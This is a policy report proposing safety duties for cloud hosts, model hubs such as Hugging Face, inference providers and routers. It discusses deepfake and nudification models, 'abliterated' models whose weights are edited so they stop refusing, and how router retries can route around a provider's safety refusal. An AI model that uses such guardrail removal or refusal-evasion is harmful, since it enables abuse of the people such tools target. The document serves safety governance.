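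A cloud company can also argue that refusing an open-weight model achieves little, because customers can get the same model from another host. Google DeepMind argues more generally that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. Testing every model in a catalogue in depth would also be wasteful, because many are small and pose little risk of the kind these frameworks address. Microsoft's framework targets the most capable models so that less capable ones don't face the same requirements.

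Microsoft and Google also have AI policies that apply beyond their frontier frameworks, so a hosted model may still face a safety review. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewrite of the company's general rules, the Responsible AI Standard. The rules now distinguish between models, platform services and applications, and between building and deploying them, according to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026). They show that Microsoft can write duties for a model it deploys but didn't build, and its frontier framework has no such duties.

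The argument that developers should do the testing works for dangerous capabilities, but much less well for safeguards. Amazon first tests the most a model can do, then tests whether the protections around it are adequate. DeepSeek could do the first test for R1, but only Amazon, or an evaluator with its permission, can test the filters, account checks and monitoring on Amazon's servers. Even for capabilities, a host can't rely on the developer's results if the developer didn't test adequately.

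The objection that customers will go elsewhere is weaker for the largest models, because few people can run them without a host. It also weakens as more hosts adopt the same rule, so Google DeepMind's point about collective action is a good reason for cloud companies to extend their pledges together.

The gap matters more as Amazon scales back its Nova models. Customers can find alternatives among the third-party models on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. A customer who replaces Nova Premier with an open-weight model on Bedrock still uses Amazon's servers, but Amazon's framework doesn't cover the replacement. Amazon is developing a new frontier model, which may bring some of that use back under the framework.

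On balance, a large cloud company should have to assess the most capable models it offers, whoever built them. It already has the staff and procedures to do this, and it controls the safeguards that the developer can't test. The duty should depend on a model's capability, so that adding a small model to its catalogue remains easy.

### A scope clause for hosted models

One sentence added to each framework would do most of the work:

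> This framework applies to every AI model that the company develops or offers to customers on its servers, whoever developed or modified it, once the model reaches the capability level at which the company would assess its own models. Duties to keep weights secret do not apply to weights that are already public.

The phrase "offers to customers on its servers" covers models in the company's catalogue, whether the company manages them or the customer starts them on a rented machine. It excludes models customers bring themselves, because the company may not know what those are. The phrase "whoever developed or modified it" includes R1, GLM-5.3 and their derivatives.

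The capability condition excludes most small models. The company needs a quick way to apply it. Microsoft already runs general benchmarks on reasoning, software engineering and similar skills, then assesses a model more deeply if its results are strong. A host could use the same benchmarks to sort its catalogue.

The exception for public weights is necessary because the frameworks require security as well as safeguards against misuse. Amazon and Google promise to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. If they applied those promises literally to hosted models, every open-weight model above the threshold would fail the security requirement, because anyone can already download its weights. The host should still protect its filters and monitoring systems from tampering.

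The company would also need to remove narrower wording elsewhere. Amazon's framework, for instance, repeatedly refers to models "developed by Amazon", and keeping those phrases would invite a dispute about which wording prevails. The company's definition of deployment should expressly include adding a model to a catalogue. Otherwise, the company could argue that the customer deploys the model by switching it on.

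Hosts wouldn't each have to test a model's capabilities, because one evaluator could do it and share the results with all of them. Each host would still test its own safeguards. Government testers might take on some of this work. The US government signed agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing open-weight models from other developers would need a further agreement. If someone modifies a model to remove its guardrails, a host could often reuse the original model's capability results but would need to test the safeguards again.

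## Writing duties for model hubs

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the company can't assess what it hosts the way a cloud company could assess its catalogue. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the hub held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. For most of them, Hugging Face only stores the files. A hub's duties therefore mostly concern what it does after learning that a model breaks the rules, plus a few checks that are cheap enough to run on every model. Hugging Face already has many of the necessary rules, and its record in applying them helps show what an agreement should add.

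### Hugging Face's rules and tools

Hugging Face launched its hub with no public rules on uploads. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove any content it had a concern about. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how a fuller policy developed. In August 2022, the company set guidelines for comments and discussions but only asked for feedback on how to treat models and datasets. In June 2023, it brought all of these under one list of restricted content, which includes sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, code designed to break into computers, and anything that breaches a model's licence.

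Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a guiding principle. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, clear violations of the current policy are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts.

Gating is a middle option between leaving a model up and removing it. With automatic gating, everyone who accepts the terms and shares contact details gets the files, as with the coding model StarCoder. With manual gating, someone decides who gets access. Meta used a version of this for Llama 2 by giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses and keeping it up to date. Hugging Face didn't verify people's contact details, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that this kind of gate may be little more than "friction theatre". Uploaders usually choose whether to gate a model, and someone who publishes a model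 with its guardrails removed has little reason to do so.

Tags for adult content have a similar weakness, because they help people find the content as well as avoid it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found tools for undressing people in photographs just by searching for demos tagged "not safe for work".

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. According to the company's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the moderation team. A woman who finds a model made to produce nude images of her would draw attention to it by reporting it this way. If she knew the address, she could email the company's safety team instead.

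Uploaders can contest a moderation decision by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act. ConductAtlas reports that the policy sets no deadline for answering a complaint.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but nobody can tell what a model will produce by reading the numbers in its file. The model may have memorised parts of its training data, as the open-weight model GPT-J did with at least 1% of its data. It may also produce things that were never in the data, such as a real person's voice speaking new words. A hub may not find out about either until people are using the model.

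Models are also tools, and most tools have good and bad uses. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a hub could consider: what the uploader intended, how people have misused the model, and how they are likely to misuse it given what it can do. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

A hub's duties could depend on a model's intended use, its actual misuse or its capabilities, but each test has a practical problem. A hub can usually infer intent from a model's name and description, but uploaders can change both. Actual misuse mostly happens on other people's computers, where the hub can't see it. Judging models by their capabilities would catch the most harm, but it would also catch many ordinary image editors, because software that can change clothing in a photo can often remove it.

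Hugging Face had no policy for such cases in the summer of 2022 and had to improvise. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan, ran it as a chatbot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Three days later, chief executive Clément Delangue wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors use it with a click. After more discussion, staff blocked access completely, saying they couldn't find a licence or gate that would limit the model to research.

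Some users objected that a model is just a tool. They had a point, because researchers could use a model that produces hate speech to build software that detects it. But Hugging Face had no way to give only researchers access to the model.

Enforcing licences doesn't avoid these judgements either. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that appears to have let people make Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. The model may well have been political satire, but the company's staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which unusually prohibited religious and political uses. Requiring hubs to enforce every licence would lead to more removals like this, so an agreement should list the specific licence breaches that hubs must act on.

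### Outsiders test the rules

In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Its users re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them there that July. Many of the models were small add-ons that make an image generator depict a particular person.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still up more than a week later. One, designed to make sexual content with a teenage likeness of an actress, had been available for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model in its article. The company removed only some of them and didn't ban the users who had uploaded the most.

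Hugging Face's policy needed a deadline and a rule for dealing with the rest of an uploader's files. A better definition of prohibited content would have made little difference, because the policy already prohibited these models and the company knew where they were.

About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported similar tools aimed at members of Congress and other public figures. None had an age gate. The model of the actress was gone, but most of the earlier uploaders seemed to still have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

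eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, persuaded Hugging Face to change its terms. It knew of cases in which Australians had downloaded models from hubs and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face now required uploaders to minimise the risk that people would use their models to make such material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms if it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the company doesn't take appropriate action.

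This arrangement combines contract and law in a way that other agreements could copy. Uploaders make a promise to the hub, and a regulator can penalise the hub if it doesn't hold them to it, so the hub has a reason to enforce terms it might otherwise ignore. But this duty covers only two kinds of misuse, which don't include sexual deepfakes of adults or help with cyberattacks. It also applies only once the hub knows about a breach, which gives the hub some reason not to look for breaches.

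In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published the study by Bouchaud and Semenzin. They examined Spaces, which are demos that run in a web browser, often on Hugging Face's own servers. For these demos, the hub is much more like an inference provider than a file store.

The researchers first tested nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to make the person topless, and seven complied. They also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had any check on what they produced, and none checked what users asked for. The review covered only the Spaces' own code, so it could have missed filters in outside services they rely on.

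To see what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding. The Spaces recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

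Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. But it may not be a lower bound, since people who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded requests.

It also isn't representative of Hugging Face's users as a whole. Even so, new tools that nobody had promoted received about 50 requests involving children in a week, which is a strong reason for a hub to check the demos it runs. By then, the duty that eSafety announced had applied to uploaders for about eight months, yet very few of the Spaces had a filter.

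Hugging Face could automate some of this checking. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that finds Spaces capable of making these images. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain that detecting nudity isn't enough, because people also make sexual images with consent. The test has to check whether the output still shows the person in the original picture.

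### Thousands of guardrail-removed models

Language models with their guardrails removed raise a different problem, because their uploaders often label them openly. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". By November, Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

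These models make up only about 0.2% of the hub, and anyone can find them with a keyword search. Hugging Face's difficulty is deciding whether they break its rules. The 2023 list prohibited content that attempts to generate code for breaking into computers, which plausibly covers a model marketed for attacks. The rule less clearly covers a model that simply answers everything, which may be why only one model was taken down.

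One reason not to remove them all is that security researchers sometimes need a model that will analyse an attack without refusing. GitHub faced a similar dispute in 2021, after it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Researchers objected that publishing such code after a fix is normal practice. GitHub then consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule than it first proposed, aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware.

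### What European law requires of a hub

Two days after AI Forensics published its study, the European Commission said it was examining the findings. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reported that the Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect. Both laws could matter to a hub, though examining a study is far short of penalising a company.

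Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can become liable for illegal content if it knows about a specific item and doesn't remove it quickly. A notice gives it that knowledge if a "diligent economic operator" could recognise the problem without a detailed legal or factual investigation. Gorwa and Veale point out that this test is hard to apply to models. It works for a file whose name indicates nude images of a particular actress, provided that the law prohibits the file, but works badly for a language model with its guardrails removed, which may have both legal and illegal uses.

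The Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. But smaller platforms still have to enforce their own terms proportionately, and EU users can demand reasons for a moderation decision and take a dispute to a certified body. So if a hub adds the duties from a voluntary pledge to its terms, those duties gain some legal backing in Europe, and uploaders gain some protection against careless removals.

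The AI Act has a more specific rule that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting developers and users, so a hub that only stores a model may fall outside it. A hub that runs the model in a Space would have a weaker case for exemption.

### Nvidia's purchase

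Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the companies don't expect to complete the sale until the first half of 2027. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* cites Nvidia's regulatory filing, which describes an agreement signed on 2 September 2026 that still needs regulators' approval. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same timetable, but Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia releases AI safety software*, wrote as though Nvidia had already paid. Until the sale closes, Hugging Face would have to sign an agreement on its own behalf, and the agreement should also bind any later owner.

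In the filing, Nvidia commits to keeping the hub open, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", and to letting people upload and download the models they choose. Those practices include removing models that break the content policy, so the commitment shouldn't prevent takedowns. But an uploader could cite the commitment against a new requirement to gate models. New duties would be easier to defend as existing practice if Hugging Face adopted them before the sale than if Nvidia added them later.

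The purchase could also pay for better moderation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company can help improve safety and model evaluation on the hub (Lilly 2026, *It's Official*). But Nvidia has published more than 500 models there, so someone outside the company should review reports about those models.

### Notice and deadlines

An agreement needs to settle when a hub counts as knowing about a model. A possible clause is:

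> The hub has notice when a report identifies a model and gives a plausible reason to think it breaks a listed rule, or when the hub's own staff or checks find such a model. The hub must accept reports privately. After confirming a breach, it must check the uploader's other models.

The last sentence addresses Transformer's 2025 finding that Hugging Face removed some of the models on a list but left up the same users' other models. Private reporting lets victims get a model removed without publicising it.

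This clause would still let a hub avoid being on notice by never checking what it hosts. The agreement should therefore also require regular keyword searches of names, descriptions and tags, which Gorwa and Veale suggest. Uploads already undergo some automatic checks. Hugging Face has a partner that scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. Uploaders will respond with coded names, as some on Civitai already do. People will also file false reports about models they dislike, and staff will have to spend time rejecting those reports.

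Download figures help with setting a deadline for removing reported models. *Deepfakes on Demand* identifies almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads between them, or about 430 each on average. A model that collected 430 downloads evenly over five months would gain about three a day. Five months is roughly how long the model of the actress had been up when Transformer reported on it. At that rate, removing a model one day after a report would allow three more downloads, and waiting a week would allow 20. Real downloads probably come in bursts, especially after publicity, which makes speed more important.

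> The hub must hide a model within 24 hours of notice if its name, description or sample images show that it is for making sexual content of a minor, or of a real person without consent. The hub must decide other cases within seven days.

The exact time limits are a matter of judgement. Short ones encourage hubs to remove material before assessing it. In 2020, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the record industry, then restored it when legal advice indicated that the complaint was wrong. The 24-hour rule requires hubs only to hide a model, because hiding is easier to reverse than deletion. Under the seven-day rule, a hub may instead leave a large language model up because it cannot test the model properly in a week.

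### Copies and repeat uploaders

Removing one file achieves little if the same user can upload it again the next day, or if another hub accepts it.

> The hub must remove identical copies of a model it has taken down and block new ones. It must share the files' digital identifiers with other signatories and suspend accounts that repeatedly upload prohibited models.

Sharing identifiers would have helped in 2025, when users moved thousands of models from Civitai to Hugging Face. It works only for identical files, because even a tiny change gives a file a new identifier, so hubs need other methods to recognise altered copies. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The agreement would extend this duty to users who frequently post models that break the hub's rules but may be legal to distribute, such as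 many deepfake tools in the United States.

A suspended user can open another account with a new email address, and a hub can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Meta first limited its LLaMA model to researchers, but someone soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The clause can still make prohibited models harder to find, which matters most for people who wouldn't know where else to look.

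### When a hub must gate a model

For models with their guardrails removed, gated access is better than a general ban because some people have good reasons to use these models. But gating makes sense only for models capable enough to do serious harm.

> The hub must gate a model with its guardrails removed if the original reaches the capability level at which cloud companies assess the models they host. It must also gate any derivative of a model that its releaser gated for safety reasons. The hub, not the uploader, must verify who gets access.

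The second sentence stops someone from defeating a releaser's gate by uploading a slightly changed copy without one.

Verifying users is the most burdensome part. If the hub checks only that an email address works, it repeats the friction theatre that Gorwa and Veale describe. If it checks identity documents, it will deter some legitimate researchers and have to protect sensitive records. Either way, one approved user can download the model and post it elsewhere.

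Another weakness is that the clause would give uploaders a reason to stop advertising that a model's guardrails have been removed, which is how a hub can find most of these models today. The hub could respond by running a small set of harmful requests on popular derivatives of the most capable models. This would cost much more than a keyword search, so the hub would probably have to use download counts to choose which derivatives to test.

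### Appeals and published counts

Hubs will wrongly remove some models and wrongly leave others up, so both uploaders and people who report models should be able to appeal. GitHub already lets users contest what its staff did or failed to do.

The hub must explain its decision to the uploader and the person who reported the model. Either can appeal within 30 days, and someone who did not make the decision must answer the appeal within 14 days. The uploader and the person who reported the model do not have to reveal their identities to each other.

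Anonymity matters because many people won't appeal if doing so reveals who they are. Under American copyright law, for instance, someone who challenges a takedown has to identify themselves, and could then face a lawsuit. GitHub set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest one type of copyright claim, but Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether developers had used its offers of legal help. Appeals also take time, so a wrongly removed model may lose most of its audience before the hub restores it, and a victim whose report the hub rejects has to wait as downloads continue.

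Hugging Face publishes some of the takedown requests it receives from governments and companies, and had listed ten by November 2023. It partly redacted the request about one Xi Jinping model, and a second model disappeared without a published request. This is too little evidence to show how the hub treats ordinary reports.

> Every three months, the hub must publish the number of reports it received under each rule, the models it removed or gated, the accounts it suspended, the appeals it upheld, and the median and longest times it took to act. It must separately count models found by its own checks.

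Reporting the longest removal time would reveal a model left up for months, which a median could hide. Separate counts of the problems a hub finds itself and those others report would show whether it looks for problems or waits for complaints. But a hub that removes models carelessly could still report impressive numbers, and one that makes reporting difficult could appear to have few problems. Outside researchers would therefore need to repeat tests like those by AI Forensics and compare their results with the hub's figures.

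## Writing duties for inference providers and clouds

An agreement can require much more of an inference provider than of a hub, because the provider handles every request. How much more depends on the service the customer buys, because a cloud company may know everything about one model on its servers and nothing about another.

### What the host knows about the model

In a catalogue service, the provider chooses the model and sells access to it through an endpoint, an address where customers' software sends requests. It knows which model it is running, can test it in advance, and handles every prompt and answer.

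In an upload service, such as Microsoft's "bring-your-own" arrangement, the customer supplies the weights and the provider runs them. Requests still pass through the provider's software, but the provider may not know what the customer trained the model to do. Because it has the file, the provider can compare it with a list of known models, read the settings that describe the model's size and design, and send the model test requests.

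A customer who rents processors gets a machine and installs whatever software they like. The provider knows who pays, which processors they use and for how long, but may not know whether the machine is running a language model.

| Duty | Catalogue service | Upload service | Processor rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor for abuse | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Complaints, payments and traffic volume |
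| Keep logs | Prompts, answers and model version | The same, plus the uploaded file's identifier | Account, machine and times of use |
| Close accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | From its logs | From its logs | Mostly when outsiders report them |
| Cut off a named model | At once, for everyone | If it recognises the file | Only by acting on a tip |

The services differ most in how easily they can cut off a named model. A catalogue provider can remove Kimi K3 from its list in minutes. An upload provider can search for copies of the published file, but the search would miss fine-tuned versions because fine-tuning changes the file. A company that rents out processors would have to inspect its customers' machines, which few customers would accept.

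Removing a model for only some customers is harder, even in a catalogue service. After the US order of June 2026 to keep foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A second letter two weeks later made an exception for some trusted partners, and Fable came back on 1 July (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). These were closed models on their developer's own service, but a company hosting an open-weight model would face the same problem. It could cut off fewer customers if it already knew who they were. During a three-week shutdown like this one, its customers could also move to another host.

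### What large providers already do

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern a model while it is running. Six monitor what happens, seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari used documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock to rate how ready each one is. He found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, including account identification, access control, output filters, rate limits and switching off a running deployment. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same scores as Ansari.

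"Ready" means that a large company sells the underlying technology, which may not satisfy a regulator. Account identification, for example, ties requests to a paying customer but isn't a full know-your-customer check. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as their total payments pass thresholds from $5 to $1,000, but these payments don't establish who the customer is. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

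The companies' record-keeping terms also differ. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. With OpenAI's approval, customers can exclude prompt content from those logs or choose zero data retention. Google has a 90-day standard tier for abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. An agreement could likewise attach logging terms to named models, which would spare customers who use only small models.

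Ansari's four vendors don't include an independent inference provider or a router, so his ratings aren't evidence that a small company could afford the same controls. Before inviting a provider or router to sign, a drafter should check its terms for the default retention period, who can opt out, whether staff can read flagged prompts, and on what grounds it can close an account. A router's promise about data covers only its own servers unless the providers behind it make the same promise.

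### Promises not to keep data

Under zero data retention, a provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and keeps neither. Law firms and hospitals may insist on this. The provider can still use a filter to check exchanges and block them as they happen, but most of the work a human investigator would do afterwards is impossible.

Someone might ask forty separate questions about growing, drying and spreading a bacterium, each of which may look like coursework. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days can notice the pattern, read the exchanges and decide whether to close the account. If it keeps nothing, it has to judge each question separately, and it can't tell police what the customer learned if they ask later, or check whether its filter blocked someone by mistake.

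A compromise is to keep a record without the text:

> A host may promise not to keep a customer's prompts and answers only if it has verified the customer's identity and still checks each exchange automatically. For 90 days, it must keep the time, account, model and result of each check.

This record would show that one account triggered the biology filter forty times, but not what the customer asked. The host could then question the customer or withdraw the privacy terms. OpenAI's approval requirement is already similar in that customers must request reduced monitoring. But a customer might ask forty innocent-looking questions without triggering the filter, and in that case the agreement would trade some safety for privacy.

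### Where the router sits

A router can hide a pattern like this from the providers behind it. If it splits a customer's forty questions among ten providers, each provider sees about four of them and may not know that they came from the same customer.

Automatic retries can make this worse. A router normally tries another provider when one is out of service. If it treats a safety refusal like any other failed request, it will try other providers until one answers, without the customer doing anything.

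A router must verify its customers' identities to the standard required of the providers it uses. It must give each provider a lasting code for each customer, and must not resend a request that a provider has refused for safety reasons. If several providers flag the same customer, the router must review the account.

The code lets a provider spot repeated abuse without learning the customer's name. Using a different code for each provider would stop providers from combining their records about a customer, though the router could still connect them. The router would have to reveal the name when a provider investigates a serious incident. A router that promises not to keep prompts could still meet these terms, because it would need only the codes and flags.

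### When a platform's rules meet a model supplier's

A request sent to Anthropic's Claude through Google's cloud has to pass both companies' checks, so whichever is stricter decides the outcome. Anthropic applies its own filters, and Ansari notes that Google separately checks images sent to the model for suspected child sexual abuse material.

An open-weight model usually arrives with only its trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. The platform's filters still work after fine-tuning because they sit outside the model. But platforms leave some of those controls to the customer, as Amazon did with its filter for R1. Google lets customers adjust the filters for four categories of content, including dangerous content, but not the filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. If the supplier adds nothing and the customer turns the adjustable filters down, few controls remain.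 An agreement should therefore require minimum controls that customers can't switch off, at least for the most capable models.

A releaser's licence can also impose duties on hosts. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot AI requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3. Moonshot presumably wrote the clause to get paid, but a releaser could use such an agreement to require hosts to screen customers and report misuse. The releaser would contract directly with the host, so these duties would not have to pass through a chain of licences. This approach would not cover small hosts, and a releaser that competes with hosts might use safety terms to weaken them.

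Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this. A dishonest host could claim to run the original model while serving one with its guardrails removed. Processors with secure enclaves can produce a cryptographic statement of which software they ran, but none of the four vendors in Ansari's study offers such a statement with its model answers. He expects adding one to take two or three years of work. Until then, an agreement has to rely on audits and test requests.

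### Identifying customers by law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to make foreign resellers carry out these checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on a January 2021 executive order about cyberattacks and an October 2023 order about AI.

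The proposed rule never took effect because the department didn't issue a final version. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which undermined the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rested mainly on the 2021 order, so the revocation doesn't fully explain why they stalled as well.

The closest thing to a successor is a November 2026 rule that works through the sale of chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, which covers remote access to advanced processors, and that it took effect on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users.

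A chip seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. To show that it didn't know, the seller has to collect the data centre's customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Even after the sale, a data centre that starts serving these customers above the limit needs permission for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

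This is a useful model for an agreement, because it gives a supplier a reason to insist on its customer's records. A hyperscaler that rents processors to a small inference provider could demand proof of identity checks in the same way.

However, the rule would do little about misuse of open-weight models. Its limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic a group of chips can do. One Nvidia H100 counts as 15,832 units, so a data centre needs 758 of them to exceed the limit. A server with eight H100s uses about 1% of the limit and has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. A data centre in Malaysia could rent Chinese companies 94 such servers, each running its own copy of Kimi K2, without needing a licence under this part of the rule.

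The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States or customers from countries not on its list. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access". The term usually means renting computing capacity, so it is unclear whether a company that only buys answers from a hosted model has "access" to the chips.

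The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power wasn't an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed that bill. The June order to Anthropic raised a related problem by treating access to a hosted model as an export. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has said potential access to a controlled item doesn't count as releasing it.

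Export law has meanwhile moved away from controlling the weights themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the 2025 licensing requirement did not apply to published weights and that BIS wasn't enforcing it. The November rule removed the requirement.

### Liability for hosting Chinese models

American officials have also considered regulating hosts directly. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites a July 2026 Axios report that the options discussed since 2025 included an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models. The Commerce Department drafted rules on Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release gave supporters of restrictions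 another chance.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report of a different option, banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. This would change little for most open-weight models, because a host can download the weights without dealing with the developer. But it could have amounted to a hosting ban for Kimi K3, because a large host needs an agreement with Moonshot. The White House also reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Catalogue providers could comply with such a ban quickly, but companies that rent out processors might not know they were breaking it.

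The administration backed off after Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and turned to making American models more competitive. Sharma still listed the hosting order as under consideration in early September. She notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through government purchases, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

The latest proposal does not cover hosts. Officials have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to disclose on their websites that they use a Chinese model, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Its sources couldn't say whether the idea was gaining support. Officials had so far "stopped short" of restricting the Chinese developers, though two House committee chairs were investigating American companies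 that use their models. The liability order is still only a reported option and has imposed no duty on hosts.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, argued that too much legal risk would scare the big clouds away from Chinese models and "drive startups to sketchier providers". This is a serious objection to making companies liable simply for hosting a model. A large cloud can avoid that liability by dropping the model, and the same customers then use a host with weaker checks. A law could reduce the problem by making a host liable only if it failed to carry out specified duties. Hosts could then keep offering the model safely, and the duties would apply equally to a model from California that had lost its guardrails.

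### Duties for each service

Some duties are cheap enough for every host:

A host must keep a verified way to contact each customer and close the account of anyone it finds using a model for a listed harm. It must report serious incidents to the body that runs the agreement within 72 hours of discovering them.

A catalogue service can do much more, but the strictest duties should apply only to models that reach the capability level set in the scope clause for hyperscalers.

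> Before giving a customer access to such a model, the host must verify the customer's identity. It must check prompts and answers for listed harms and keep flagged exchanges for 90 days, unless it has agreed to keep only the results of its checks. It must be able to withdraw the model from one customer, one country or everyone within 24 hours.

The last requirement is there because of the June shutdown. Hosts should rehearse a partial withdrawal. A business that builds a chatbot should also have to pass on a code for each of its users, as a router does, because the identity check covers only the business.

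An upload service has to find out what it is running:

The host must ask which model the customer's weights come from and compare the files with the signatories' shared list of prohibited models. If the original model reaches the capability level, the catalogue duties apply. If the customer will not name the original model, the host must test the customer's model or refuse to run it.

Customers can lie about their models. A host could easily catch some lies, such as a claim that a file with a trillion parameters came from a small chat model. It would miss a customer who correctly names the original model but hides that they removed its guardrails. The catalogue duties would still cover that customer's requests.

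For processor rental, the duty should depend on the size of the rental:

The host must verify the identity and ultimate owner of any customer who rents 500 GB or more of processor memory at once, counting linked accounts together. If the customer sells access to models, the host's contract must require the customer to perform the duties of a catalogue or upload service.

The figure is the memory that a trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. Many customers doing other work, such as scientific simulation, will also reach it, and they would have to go through one identity check. The figure will need to fall as developers fit more ability into smaller models. The second sentence covers inference providers that never signed the agreement but run on a signatory's machines. The host can't watch their traffic, so it would have to ask for an audit or send test requests as an ordinary customer.

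### What the duties would cost

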